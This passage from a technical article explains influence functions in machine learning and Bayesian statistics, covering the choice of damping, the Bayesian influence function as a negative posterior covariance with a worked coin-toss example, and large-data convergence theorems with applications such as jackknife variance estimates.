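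The estimates agree with the PBRF far better than with retraining. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the figures were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. For LeNet, another image classifier, the ordinary correlation with the PBRF was 0.93, but the rank correlation was only 0.52. A few large changes may account for much of the higher figure.

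Some of this agreement is by construction, since the estimate and the PBRF use the same λ and start from the same parameters. Bae and colleagues also ran a less circular test, without the penalty or the divergence. They continued training twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the results, which cancels much of the effect of training for longer. On the digit classifier, this difference had a correlation of 0.73 with the influence estimates, compared with 0.21 for ordinary continued training without the example. For clothing images, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.05. At a damping of 0.001, unfinished training seems to have hidden a good deal of real agreement, although the correlations for the PBRF were still higher, at 0.98 and 0.91.

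Several researchers have since adopted the PBRF as their standard. Grosse and colleagues tested their large-scale influence estimates against it in 2023, and Choi and colleagues used it in 2026 to study the removal of whole groups of examples. People usually estimate a group's effect by adding up the influences of its examples. For each of three models, Choi and colleagues removed 100 random groups and measured the loss on 100 test examples. The plain sum already ranked the groups accurately. Rescaling it by a single factor, to allow for the curvature lost with the removed examples, brought the predicted changes closer to the PBRF's for all three models. When they removed 30% of the training data from a logistic regression, the rescaled sum predicted the PBRF's loss changes with a median R² of 0.891. Splitting each group into two clusters and rescaling each cluster's predicted shift separately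 raised this to 0.945. For an image network that lost 1% of its data, splitting raised the R² less, from 0.965 to 0.975.

These figures are high, but they measure only how closely the estimates follow the PBRF. Choi and colleagues used the same damping in the estimates and in the PBRF, so their experiment can't show whether that damping was a sensible choice.

Dixon and colleagues rely on the PBRF for interpretation rather than testing. They use influence scores to choose which examples of a concept to weight most heavily when steering a language model's internal activations. In their account, the inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions in which a small step would strongly change the model's predictions on the reference data. An example then scores highly if it promotes the concept without changing much else. This account fits the objective above, which penalizes changes to predictions,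 but it holds only while λ is small enough for differences in curvature to matter.

### Choosing a value

Many authors set λ to a fixed number. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their neural network, and Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for most of theirs. Neither value automatically suits another model, because the effect of damping depends on the size of λ relative to the eigenvalues. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies every eigenvalue by ten, so λ would also have to be ten times larger to give the same ranking.

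Curvature can also differ between the layers of one network, so a single λ may be strong damping in one layer and negligible in another. Dixon and colleagues compute influence layer by layer and allow a separate λ for each weight matrix. Each λ could be set to a fixed fraction of the average curvature eigenvalue for that matrix. This adjusts for scale, but large eigenvalues dominate the average. With eigenvalues of 10 and 0.01, a tenth of the average is about 0.5, which is enough to remove 98% of the contribution from the direction with the smaller eigenvalue.

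Another approach is to take λ from the training run. For their main comparisons, Wang and colleagues used the value implied by SOURCE, which approximates the derivative of the whole training process rather than the movement of a minimum. This is appealing because damping resembles early stopping, and a direction too flat for training to move far along it probably shouldn't dominate the score.

Direct measurements of how scores depend on λ are harder to find than recommended values of λ. Bae and colleagues varied λ from 0.000001 to 0.5 and reported how the five parts of the discrepancy changed, which shows the trade-off between the damping gap and the other errors. They did not identify a best value for predicting retraining results.

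Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence by testing how much the shallow directions contribute. They judged influence estimates by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the attribution method's predictions and the results measured by retraining the model on many random subsets of the data. On images of digits and of clothing, with λ at 0.0001, they kept only the directions with eigenvalues above a cutoff, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. High cutoffs lowered the LDS considerably. The LDS also kept rising after the solver had converged in the steep directions, because the shallow ones were still improving.

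A cutoff filters more harshly than damping, but a λ of 0.1 suppresses most of what a cutoff of 0.1 removes. Strong damping would therefore probably discard information that helps predict retraining on these two tasks. The evidence is limited to small image classifiers, and the eigenvalues came from an approximation to G.

### Numerical repair or part of the definition?

Koh and Liang introduced damping as a repair, and many people still regard it that way. Ma and Nyarko argue that a large λ makes the computation stable but biases the result, which approaches the damped inverse instead of the true one. On this view, λ should be as small as the computation allows. They argue this from the formula, and their plots vary the number of steps and the step size, not λ.

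Bae and colleagues instead treat damping as part of what the estimate measures. They were responding to earlier work that called influence functions in deep networks "fragile" because the estimates often failed to predict the results of retraining.

The repair view works well when every direction is either steep or exactly flat, because the estimate then converges as λ goes to zero. But neural networks also have many directions in between. With 50,000 training examples and a direction whose eigenvalue is 0.000001, the undamped formula predicts that removing an example whose gradient has a component of 1 along that direction would move the parameters 20 units along it. The quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance. If the network had converged, the true inverse would still give the correct slope for an infinitesimal change, but it would poorly predict the effect of removing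 the example. Treating all damping as bias therefore assumes that the undamped answer is worth recovering, which is doubtful for these directions.

The other view, however, doesn't determine λ. A larger λ changes both the estimate and the PBRF, and it usually brings them closer together because it keeps the parameters where the linear approximation is accurate. In the running example, the approximation error falls almost to zero as λ grows, but so does the predicted effect of removing the observation 6. Close agreement with the PBRF is therefore a good test of a solver, but it doesn't justify preferring one λ over another. The choice of λ has to rest on something else, such as the length of a training run or the purpose of the estimate.

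Retraining is one possible outside check on λ, but the result depends on the kind of retraining. On the digit classifier, Ma and Nyarko's estimator had a correlation of only about 0.02 with the effects of removing single examples, although its LDS, which is based on retraining on random subsets, was about 0.49. Randomness in training can easily hide the small effect of removing one example, so single removals provide little evidence about whether λ is too large. Retraining on random subsets gives a clearer signal because it changes much more of the data.

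Some uses may not need a retraining target. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled examples requires a useful ranking, not an exact forecast. In their test on digits with corrupted labels, both the PBRF and influence functions helped find the errors. Grosse and colleagues are more cautious about the PBRF. They expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of a model's representations. They did not test how well the PBRF captures the parts of training that interest them.

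It seems better to treat λ as part of the definition whenever the model is a neural network, and to report it with the scores and the solver's step size and number of steps. A developer who wants to predict retraining can then tune λ against retrained models, like any other setting. In a convex model with a well-conditioned Hessian, a small λ makes almost no difference. In Bae and colleagues' logistic regressions, the gap due to damping was zero to three decimal places.

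## Influence as a posterior covariance of losses

Most difficulties with the classical formula, damped or not, come from the matrix it inverts. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) avoids the inversion because it equals the negative of a posterior covariance, and the proof takes a few lines of calculus.

### Deriving the identity

As before, φ(w) is any quantity that depends on the parameters. The prior is π(w) from here on, to keep the two apart. With data weights v, the posterior average of φ is a ratio of two integrals, E_v[φ] = N(v)/Z(v), where

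N(v) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−Σ_k v_k l_k(w)) π(w) dw,

Z(v) = ∫ exp(−Σ_k v_k l_k(w)) π(w) dw.

Z is the normalizing constant, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight v_i appears only in the exponents, so differentiating either integral with respect to v_i just multiplies its integrand by −l_i(w). With all weights at 1, this gives

N′/Z = −E[φ l_i] and Z′/Z = −E[l_i].

By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z), so

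BIF(i, φ) = −E[φ l_i] + E[φ] E[l_i] = −Cov(l_i, φ).

The product of the two means comes from the normalizing constant. Adding a small weight δ to example i multiplies the density at each w by exp(−δ l_i(w)), which lowers it wherever the loss is positive. Normalizing then raises the density by the same factor everywhere. As a result, parameter settings where l_i is below its average gain probability and the others lose it. Without the product of means, adding a constant to l_i would change the influence, even though it doesn't change the posterior.

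Taking the derivative inside the integral is the only step that needs justifying. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2018), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, justify it with the dominated convergence theorem, which requires a single integrable function that bounds the integrand at all the weights considered. For data weights, it is enough that both integrals converge absolutely at some v_i slightly below 1 and some v_i slightly above. This condition can fail. For example, a single observation from a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails) and a flat prior give a posterior with no mean to differentiate. Failure is unlikely for neural networks if the prior is Gaussian, the losses are never negative and φ grows no faster than some power of w.

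If this condition holds, the identity is exact for any posterior, including one that is skewed, has several peaks or is based on very little data. Unlike the classical formula, it doesn't require a minimum, a Hessian or even gradients with respect to w. The loss can therefore have kinks, and φ can be discontinuous, such as an indicator of whether the model classifies a test image correctly. Using the derivative to predict the effect of removing data is still an extrapolation.

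### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin landed heads six times and tails four times, and let w be its probability of heads. The loss is −log w on each head and −log(1 − w) on each tail. With a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to w⁶(1 − w)⁴, and its mean is 7/12, or about 0.583.

If φ(w) = w, the quantity of interest is the posterior mean. The covariance of −log w with w under this posterior is −5/144, so the influence of one head is 5/144. The coin is simple enough that we can check this directly. If one head has weight v, the posterior mean is (6 + v)/(11 + v), and its slope at v = 1 is also 5/144.

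The formula thus predicts that removing a head lowers the mean by 0.0347. Without that head the mean is 6/11, so the true fall is 0.0379. The prediction is too small by a twelfth of the true change. (The classical formula starts from the minimum of the loss, 0.6. It predicts a fall of 0.040 when a head is removed, and the minimum really falls by 0.044. These are answers about a different quantity, and here the prior and the small number of tosses keep them apart.)

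Each tail has an influence of −7/144. The ten influences add up to 2/144, whereas classical influences at a minimum of the total loss add up to zero. In general, the Bayesian influences add up to −Cov(L, φ), which is the effect of raising all the data weights together, or equivalently of raising the inverse temperature β. The uniform prior has mean 0.5 and the tosses average 0.6, so giving all the tosses more weight moves the posterior mean slightly further from the prior mean.

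Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, uses the same kind of perturbation to detect conflict between a prior and the data. The measure of conflict is twice the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood, divided by the sum of the posterior variances of the individual observations' log-likelihoods. In a model of 235 heart transplants, moving the prior mean of one parameter away from its best-fitting value raised this ratio from 1.9 to 2.9.

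### The next correction

Differentiating the covariance once more gives the curvature of the posterior average as a function of the weights:

∂²E_v[φ] / ∂v_i ∂v_j = E[(φ − E[φ]) (l_i − E[l_i]) (l_j − E[l_j])].

The right-hand side is the third joint cumulant of φ, l_i and l_j, written κ(φ, l_i, l_j) below. To derive it, we apply the first-order rule to each of the three averages in −E[φ l_i] + E[φ] E[l_i] and collect the terms. If the weights change by δ_1, …, δ_n, the posterior average then changes by approximately

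−Σ_i δ_i Cov(l_i, φ) + ½ Σ_i Σ_j δ_i δ_j κ(φ, l_i, l_j).

*W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) describes the second-order formula as less well known than the first-order one but equally useful. For a head in the coin example, the cumulant is −10/1728. Including it raises the predicted fall from 0.0347 to 0.0376, which removes more than 90% of the error.

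The correction matters more for groups. Removing two heads lowers the posterior mean from 7/12 to 1/2, a fall of 0.0833. Adding the two individual influences predicts a fall of 0.0694, and the second-order formula predicts 0.0810. Half of this correction comes from the cross terms, in which i and j are different tosses. A sum of individual influences omits these terms, which capture the increase in each head's influence when the other is removed.

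The first-order estimate can fail badly, which is easiest to see in linear regression. There, Plummer compares a small change in a point's weight with deleting the point. Both measures describe how far the whole posterior moves, on a common scale. For a point with a leverage of 0.5 and a residual of one standard deviation, the local measure is 0.63 and the deletion measure is 1.19. At a leverage of 0.9, they are 1.3 and 10.4. As the leverage approaches 1, the deletion measure grows without limit but the local one does not, so the covariance is least reliable for the most influential points.

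Similar caution applies to models used in practice. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) uses an approximation to look for small sets of observations whose removal would overturn a Bayesian conclusion, without rerunning the analysis for each set. The approximation was accurate for simple models such as linear regression, but its performance was mixed for hierarchical models, in which groups of observations have their own parameters. A parameter that depends on only a few observations can change a lot when one of them is removed, however large the whole data set is.

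### The matrix of loss covariances

Taking φ to be the loss on another example gives one influence for every pair of examples. The covariances behind them form an n-by-n matrix W, with

W_ij = Cov(l_i, l_j),

so that the influence of i on j is −W_ij. Statisticians usually define W with log-likelihoods instead of losses. This gives the same matrix, because the two minus signs cancel.

W is positive semidefinite because, for any real numbers a_i, the sum Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j W_ij is the posterior variance of the combined loss Σ_i a_i l_i, which can't be negative. The influence of an example on its own loss is −W_ii, so a little more weight on an example can never raise its average loss. The Bayesian formula guarantees this for every posterior, while the classical formula guarantees it only if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues.

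For the coin, W has only three distinct values off and on the diagonal, because all heads have the same loss and so do all tails:

| Pair of tosses | Covariance of losses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Head and head | 0.067 | 1 |
| Tail and tail | 0.134 | 1 |
| Head and tail | −0.087 | −0.92 |

The matrix also measures how far a reweighting moves the posterior as a whole. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are the same. For weights close to 1, the divergence between the original posterior and the reweighted one is approximately

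½ (v − 1)ᵀ W (v − 1),

where v − 1 is the list of changes in weight. Plummer notes that other smooth divergences give the same expression up to a constant factor. When one head is removed from the coin data, the formula gives 0.033 and the exact divergence is 0.036. For a tail the approximation is 0.067, about twice as large, since tails were rarer and each of them constrains w more.

Thomas, MacEachern and Peruggia (2018), in *Reconciling Curvature and Importance Sampling Based Procedures for Summarizing Case Influence*, connect this curvature with importance sampling, a second way of studying deletions. Given draws from the full posterior, we can approximate the posterior without example i by weighting each draw in proportion to exp(l_i(w)), which cancels that example's contribution. The log weight is l_i plus a constant, so for independent observations the covariance matrix of the log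 weights is W. Thomas and colleagues use this matrix to summarize the influence of many observations in a few dimensions.

The summary comes from the eigenvectors of W, each a pattern of changes to the data weights. For the coin, the leading eigenvector raises the weight of every head and lowers the weight of every tail, and it accounts for 96% of the sum of the eigenvalues. This pattern is expected because it pushes w in a single direction. In a larger problem, the leading eigenvectors can reveal groups of observations that matter together but seem unimportant individually.

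Plummer applied a version of this to data on hourly bicycle hire in Washington in 2011, after rescaling W by each observation's leverage to make unusual outcomes stand out. The most unusual hour began at midnight on 2 May, when crowds gathered in the city after the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death.

Iba interprets W as a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two objects by taking an inner product of their features. An example's features are its losses at every possible w, and the posterior determines how much each w counts. The kernel applies to any two examples, whether or not they were in the training set. Two examples are similar if the same changes to the model make both easier or harder to predict. Iba also shows that projecting the log-likelihoods onto the leading eigenvectors changes any influence by at most an amount that depends on the eigenvalues left out. This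 could make the second-order correction practical for large data sets, where it would otherwise require a cumulant for every pair of examples.

### Correlations in place of covariances

A covariance is large if the two losses move together closely, but also if one of them simply varies a lot. Kreer and colleagues found that examples with highly variable losses could dominate the raw scores. They therefore also compute a normalized influence, dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses:

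normalized BIF(i, j) = −Cov(l_i, l_j) / √(Var(l_i) Var(l_j)).

This is minus the correlation of the two losses, and it always lies between −1 and 1.

Normalizing discards the size of the effect. For a fixed test example j, dividing by the standard deviation of l_j doesn't affect the ranking of training examples, but dividing by that of l_i does. In the coin data, a tail has a larger raw influence on a head's loss than another head does (0.087 against 0.067 in magnitude). Normalizing reverses the order, giving 0.92 for the tail and 1 for the head. A training example whose loss barely varies under the posterior can have a correlation near 1 with a test example but almost no effect on it.

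Normalized scores also can't be added to predict the effect of removing a group of examples, because each score is divided by a different number. Covariances are the right choice for predicting the effect of changing the data, while correlations are better for finding examples that the model treats as related. Kreer and colleagues used correlations this way for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens (words or parts of words), so its covariances split into one term for each pair of tokens. The strongest correlations were between words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between numerals and their spellings, such as "3" and "three".

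### From priors to neural networks

Statisticians first used the identity mainly to study priors. A prior is partly a matter of judgement, so a careful analyst wants to know how much a conclusion would change under a slightly different one. Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, showed that the derivative of a posterior average with respect to a change in the prior is a posterior covariance. In the simplest case, this covariance is between the quantity of interest and the ratio of the added prior density to the original one. Gustafson studied averages instead of the whole posterior because local measures of the whole posterior's sensitivity to the prior tend to grow without limit as data accumulate, even though in practice analysts with different priors come to agree.

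Others published versions of the result around the same time or earlier. Physicists also know it, as a relation between how a system responds to a small disturbance and how it fluctuates when left alone.

The identity became more useful as Bayesian statisticians came to rely on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a posterior without computing its normalizing constant. Analysts who wanted to test a prior often reran the whole simulation with different settings. Pérez, Martín and Rufo (2006), in *MCMC-based local parametric sensitivity estimations*, instead estimated the sensitivities and their sampling errors from the existing draws.

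Millar and Stewart (2007), in *Assessment of locally influential observations in Bayesian models*, studied changes to data weights rather than priors. They proposed measuring an observation's influence by the posterior variance of its log-likelihood, which is a diagonal entry of W. They also gave a simple condition under which the reweighted posterior is a proper distribution. In the same year, van der Linde (2007), in *Local Influence on Posterior Distributions under Multiplicative Modes of Perturbation*, obtained the same variance with a more general argument covering changes to the prior and the likelihood together. As an observation's weight falls from 1 to 0, the full posterior changes into the posterior without that observation, and the variance measures how quickly this change begins.

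In 2018 Giordano, Broderick and Jordan used the identity to compute covariances from derivatives. Variational methods replace a posterior with a simpler distribution that is quicker to find, and they often estimate averages well but variances badly. Since a covariance equals a derivative of an average, they could get better covariances from how the averages changed when they perturbed the model slightly.

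Giordano and Broderick (2024), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, used the method for Jaeckel's original purpose, in their case to estimate how much a posterior mean would vary if someone collected a new data set of the same kind. The bootstrap, the usual method, requires a separate MCMC run for each of many resampled data sets. Their estimate needs only one run because it uses the spread of the influences across observations.

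For the coin, subtracting the average influence from each of the ten influences and summing the squares gives 0.0167. This is exactly the variance of the posterior mean over repeated sets of ten tosses of a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. The posterior variance of w, which measures the uncertainty about w given the one set of tosses observed, is 0.0187. Giordano and Broderick prove that this variance estimate becomes accurate as data accumulate if the number of parameters stays fixed and the posterior approaches a bell curve. The estimate is generally inconsistent when the number of parameters grows with the data, although they found it useful in several such models.

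This earlier work dealt with statistical models whose posteriors MCMC could explore reasonably well. Kreer and colleagues adapted the covariance to neural networks in a paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their main change was to restrict the posterior to the neighbourhood of one trained network. This network need not be at a minimum, so the definition applies at any point during training. They estimate the covariances by sampling, which is hard to do well for a large network.

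### A shift in an average

The BIF predicts how the posterior average of φ will change, not what will happen to one trained network. Kreer and colleagues relate it to distributional data attribution, which concerns how removing data changes the whole distribution of trained models, but the BIF captures only the change in a mean.

A score of zero therefore doesn't imply that an example has no effect. Suppose we add a fourth observation, 3, to the earlier observations 1, 2 and 6, whose average is also 3. Its influence on the posterior mean of w would be zero by symmetry, but giving it more weight would still narrow the posterior around the same mean.

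The posterior average of a loss can also change when no individual solution moves. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two narrow peaks, A and B, and the losses on examples i and j are both 0 at A and 1 at B, and flat near each peak. The covariance of the two losses is ¼, so the BIF is −¼. Extra weight on i shifts probability from B to A, which lowers the average loss on j. The classical influence is zero at either peak because the gradients there are zero. Slightly reweighting i and continuing to train a network at A would therefore not change its loss on j, but someone who trained many networks from scratch with the new weight might find that more of them end up at A.

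If the peaks are far apart, restricting the posterior to the neighbourhood of one network removes most of this effect, because the distant peak then has almost no probability. If they are close, the restricted posterior can still cover both, and the covariance will include variation between them.

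## The large-data limit in regular models

If a model is regular, meaning that its loss has a unique minimum with an invertible Hessian, its posterior is unlikely to be split between separate peaks once there is enough data. The posterior narrows around the minimum, and the covariance approaches the classical formula. Both estimates shrink as n grows, but the difference between them shrinks faster.

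### From a covariance to two gradients

Write u = w − w* for the displacement from the minimum. The total loss has no slope at w*, so nearby it is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ uᵀHu.

Over a small enough region the prior is nearly constant, and the posterior is then roughly proportional to exp(−½ uᵀHu). This is a Gaussian centred at w* with covariance H⁻¹. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with this Gaussian. Since H grows in proportion to n, the posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

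The losses become simpler as the posterior narrows. Expanding the loss of example i around w* gives

l_i(w) = l_i(w*) + ∇l_iᵀu + ½ uᵀ(∇²l_i)u + …

Across a width of 1/√n, the linear term varies by about 1/√n and the quadratic term by about 1/n. With 10,000 examples and derivatives near 1, that is 0.01 against 0.0001, so the loss is almost a straight line over the region that the posterior covers. The same goes for φ. Constants don't affect a covariance, which leaves

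Cov(l_i, φ) ≈ Cov(∇l_iᵀu, ∇φᵀu) = ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇l_i.

The negative of this expression is the classical influence function. The covariance supplies the inverse Hessian without matrix inversion, because the posterior variance in each direction is already the inverse of the curvature there. The result is of order 1/n, so ten times as much data makes a typical influence ten times smaller.

### The mean again

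For the mean of n observations with a flat prior, the posterior is exactly Gaussian with variance 1/n, and we can compute the Bayesian influence without approximation. In terms of u and the residual r_i, the loss is

l_i = ½ r_i² − r_i u + ½ u².

The linear parts of l_i and l_j have covariance r_i r_j/n. The quadratic parts have covariance ¼ Var(u²), and for a Gaussian of variance 1/n this is 1/(2n²). The linear parts are uncorrelated with the quadratic ones because the Gaussian is symmetric. Therefore

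BIF(i, l_j) = −r_i r_j/n − 1/(2n²).

With ten observations and residuals of 1 and 2, the Bayesian influence is −0.205 and the classical one −0.2. With a hundred observations they are −0.02005 and −0.02, so the difference falls from 2.5% to 0.25%.

A small difference can still change the sign if the classical influence is close to zero. With ten observations and residuals of 0.1 and −0.2, the classical influence is 0.002 and the Bayesian one is −0.003, so whether the example counts as helpful or harmful depends on which is used. With ten times as much data and the same residuals, the Bayesian influence would also be positive.

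The correction also grows with the number of parameters. If each observation is a list of d numbers and w is their mean, the formula becomes −r_i·r_j/n − d/(2n²), where the dot stands for the inner product. If each number has variance 1 and j is a test example, the inner product has a typical size of √d, so the correction is about √d/(2n) of a typical influence. With a thousand observations, this is 5% for ten thousand parameters and 50% for a million. In this model the correction is the same for every i, so it doesn't affect the ranking of training examples, but there is no reason to expect that in general.

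### All the terms of order 1/n²

The mean is unusually simple because its losses are quadratic and its posterior is exactly Gaussian. In most models, several other corrections are just as large. The table gives them for a single parameter and a flat prior. L₃ and L₄ are the third and fourth derivatives of the total loss at w*, and primes denote derivatives of φ and l_i. The last column evaluates the corrections for the earlier coin that landed heads six times in ten, with φ(w) = w and one head as example i.

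| What the term comes from | Contribution to Cov(l_i, φ) | Contribution to the head's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Both slopes (classical) | φ′l_i′/H | 0.0400 |
| Both curvatures | φ″l_i″/(2H²) | 0 |
| One slope and the other third derivative | (φ′l_i‴ + φ‴l_i′)/(2H²) | 0.0027 |
| One slope and the other curvature | −(φ′l_i″ + φ″l_i′) L₃/H³ | 0.0027 |
| Posterior variance different from 1/H | φ′l_i′ (L₃²/H⁴ − L₄/(2H³)) | −0.0113 |

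The contributions add up to 0.0340, and the exact influence is 0.0347. A prior that slopes or curves near w* adds further terms of the same order.

For any number of parameters, Kreer and colleagues give the product of curvatures as ½ tr(H_φ H⁻¹ H_i H⁻¹), where H_φ and H_i are the Hessians of φ and l_i, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They leave the terms with third derivatives inside a general sum of higher-order terms. Because they assume the posterior is exactly Gaussian, the last two rows of the table don't appear in their expansion. A Gaussian is symmetric, so a slope and a curvature are uncorrelated, and they set its variance to 1/H.

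This doesn't affect their conclusion that the leading term is the classical influence function, but it means their expansion can't be used to correct the classical formula. For the coin, the Gaussian terms alone give 0.0427, which is further from the exact 0.0347 than the classical 0.0400 is. The coin's posterior is skewed and narrower than the Laplace approximation, and the narrowness has the larger effect.

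A shorter argument explains why every correction is of order 1/n². The posterior average of φ equals φ at the minimum plus a gap of order 1/n. The Bayesian influence is the derivative of this sum with respect to one data weight. The derivative of the first term is the classical influence, so the correction is the derivative of the gap. A single weight makes up about 1/n of the total, so this derivative is about 1/n of the gap, which is of order 1/n². For the mean, with φ = l_j, the gap is half the posterior variance, or 1/(2n), and its derivative is the −1/(2n²) found above.

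### Why convergence of the posterior isn't enough

The usual justification for the Laplace approximation is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which Kreer and colleagues also cite. By this theorem, the posterior of a regular model with a fixed number of parameters approaches a Gaussian in total variation as the amount of data grows. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

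Two distributions can be close in this sense and still have very different covariances, because a tiny amount of probability can add a lot to a variance if it lies far away. Suppose that with probability 1 − 1/n, w is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and that otherwise w equals 1. The total variation distance from the Gaussian is at most 1/n, yet the variance of w is about 2/n, which remains twice that of the Gaussian as n grows. If w equals √n instead of 1 in the second case, its variance doesn't shrink as n grows.

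The posterior of a regular model doesn't normally behave like this, since the probability of distant parameters falls exponentially with n. But proving this takes a separate argument, with conditions on φ and the losses far from w* as well as near it. The error in that argument must also shrink faster than 1/n, because the covariance is itself of order 1/n.

### What Giordano and Broderick proved

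Giordano and Broderick supply such an argument. They assume that:

- the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which the model may describe wrongly;
- the number of parameters stays fixed as n grows;
- the prior is a proper distribution, is positive everywhere and has four continuous derivatives near the point where the posterior concentrates;
- the losses also have four continuous derivatives there, and a function of the example with a finite mean square bounds the fourth;
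- the expected loss has a unique minimum with a positive definite Hessian, and with probability approaching 1 no distant parameter setting fits the data as well.

The quantity φ must have three continuous derivatives and a finite average under the prior. If φ depends on a data point, as a loss does, φ and its derivatives must also stay bounded in mean square over the data set.

Their first theorem expands a posterior average around the posterior's peak ŵ, which differs from w* by an amount of order 1/n because of the prior. With one parameter, and leaving the prior's small effect on the derivatives aside, it reads

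E[φ] = φ(ŵ) + φ″/(2H) − φ′L₃/(2H²) + a remainder of order 1/n².

Both corrections are of order 1/n. The first arises because the average of a curved function differs from its value at the centre of the distribution, and the second because the mean of a skewed distribution differs from its peak.

To get the covariance, we apply the expansion to each average in E[φ l_i] − E[φ] E[l_i]. Skewness changes each average at order 1/n, but these changes cancel in the covariance because, by the product rule, the first derivative of φ l_i is φ′l_i + φ l_i′. Skewness therefore affects the covariance only at order 1/n². The second derivative of φ l_i contains an extra 2φ′l_i′, which doesn't cancel and contributes φ′l_i′/H to the covariance.

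Series of this kind were already known. The theorem adds control over how the remainder depends on the data point. The remainder for example i is at most about R_i/n², ignoring logarithmic factors, and the average of R_i² over the data set stays bounded.

Anyone who uses all the influences at once needs more than a proof that the error vanishes for each fixed example, because a few of the n examples may still have large errors, particularly if the model is wrong. Suppose we multiply the influences by n, so that they keep a constant size, and all but one of them have negligible errors. If the remaining one has an error of √n, and it belongs to a different example each time n grows, then the error for any given example eventually vanishes but the mean squared error stays at 1.

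The bound on the average of R_i² rules this out. It also implies that no R_i can grow faster than √n, so the error in any covariance with a fixed φ is at most of order n^(−3/2), again ignoring logarithms. This is smaller than the leading term, which is of order 1/n. For a fixed test example, the Bayesian and classical scores therefore converge uniformly over the training set, although examples with very small scores can still change places in the ranking.

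The second theorem concerns the Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife, the variance estimate that adds up the squared influences after subtracting their mean. It needs two matrices:

- J = H/n, the mean-loss Hessian;
- I = (1/n) Σ_i ∇l_i ∇l_iᵀ, the average outer product of the example gradients (here I is not the identity matrix).

According to the theorem, n times the estimate approaches

∇φᵀ J⁻¹ I J⁻¹ ∇φ,

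which is the correct limiting variance of √n times the posterior mean. Statisticians call J⁻¹IJ⁻¹ the sandwich covariance. The Laplace approximation has J⁻¹ in its place, and the two agree if I = J, as they do in the limit when the model is correct.

For the observations 1, 2 and 6, the posterior variance of the mean differs from the sum of the squared influences on w. The posterior variance is 1/3 however scattered the observations are, because the model assumes they have variance 1. The sum reflects their actual scatter and is 14/9, or about 1.56.

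### Tests and applications

Giordano and Broderick tested the variance estimate on 56 regression models from a textbook, each with 40 to 3,020 observations. They compared 768 variances and covariances with those from the bootstrap. Most of the estimates were well within 50% of the bootstrap's. For the larger data sets, simulation noise could account for most of the remaining differences, but for the smaller ones the method was no closer to the bootstrap than the ordinary posterior covariance. The original MCMC runs and the influence calculation together took 58 minutes, while 200 bootstrap samples per model took about 267 hours.

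They also fitted a survival model to records of 181 bats over 19 surveys. The influence-based variances were close to the bootstrap variances for the average survival probability and for the probability of spotting a bat that is present. For the variability of survival over time, the influence-based variance differed from the bootstrap variance by more than simulation noise, but the posterior variance was even further from it.

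In a model of the 2016 US presidential election with 361 national polls, the posterior variance of the predicted vote was more than ten times as large as the sampling variance, whether estimated with influence functions or the bootstrap. The two estimates again differed by more than noise could explain, but both led to the conclusion that more polls of the same kind would have done little to reduce the uncertainty. The bootstrap took about 1,231 hours, while the single MCMC run used for the influence-based estimate took about 27.

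These comparisons support the large-data argument only indirectly. They test a sum of squared influences, in which errors for individual observations can average out, and the bootstrap is itself an approximation.

Later work has used the method mainly where the model is clearly wrong. *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data* (Ji, Lee and Rabe-Hesketh, 2024) applies it to quantile regression, which predicts a percentile of an outcome, such as the 90th, instead of its mean. The usual Bayesian version uses an asymmetric Laplace likelihood because maximizing it gives the standard estimate, even though nobody thinks the data follow that distribution. Analysts often set the likelihood's scale parameter to 1 for no particular reason. The posterior variance is proportional to that parameter in large samples, so the reported uncertainty is then largely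 arbitrary.

In simulations with 200 and 1,000 observations, standard errors from the infinitesimal jackknife gave intervals with good coverage, especially when the model estimated the scale parameter instead of fixing it. For clustered data, such as pupils within schools, Ji and colleagues sum the influences within each cluster and treat each cluster as one unit.

The quantile regression loss, like the hinge loss, consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink, so a Hessian computed from the data is useless. The average loss over a population is still curved, and the posterior's width reflects that curvature. Giordano and Broderick's theorems don't cover this loss because they require four derivatives, but the simulations suggest that the covariance works even when the proof's conditions don't hold.

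The second application, *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Luo and Ji, 2026), covers six quantities that social scientists often report, such as effect sizes and the share of variance a model explains. Most are ratios or products of parameters, so conventional robust standard errors require a separate derivation for each. The covariance formula requires only the quantity's value at each posterior draw.

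When the simulated data had heavier tails and more uneven noise than the model assumed, the posterior standard deviation was much too small, while the influence-based standard error stayed close to the bootstrap's. When the model was correct, all three agreed. According to Luo and Ji, a typical bootstrap with 200 refits takes roughly 60 times as much computation as their method.

### When the parameters multiply with the data

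The theorems require a fixed number of parameters, so they don't cover a hierarchical model in which every new group of observations adds parameters. The shared parameters may still have a narrow posterior, but the local ones, which each belong to a single group, don't.

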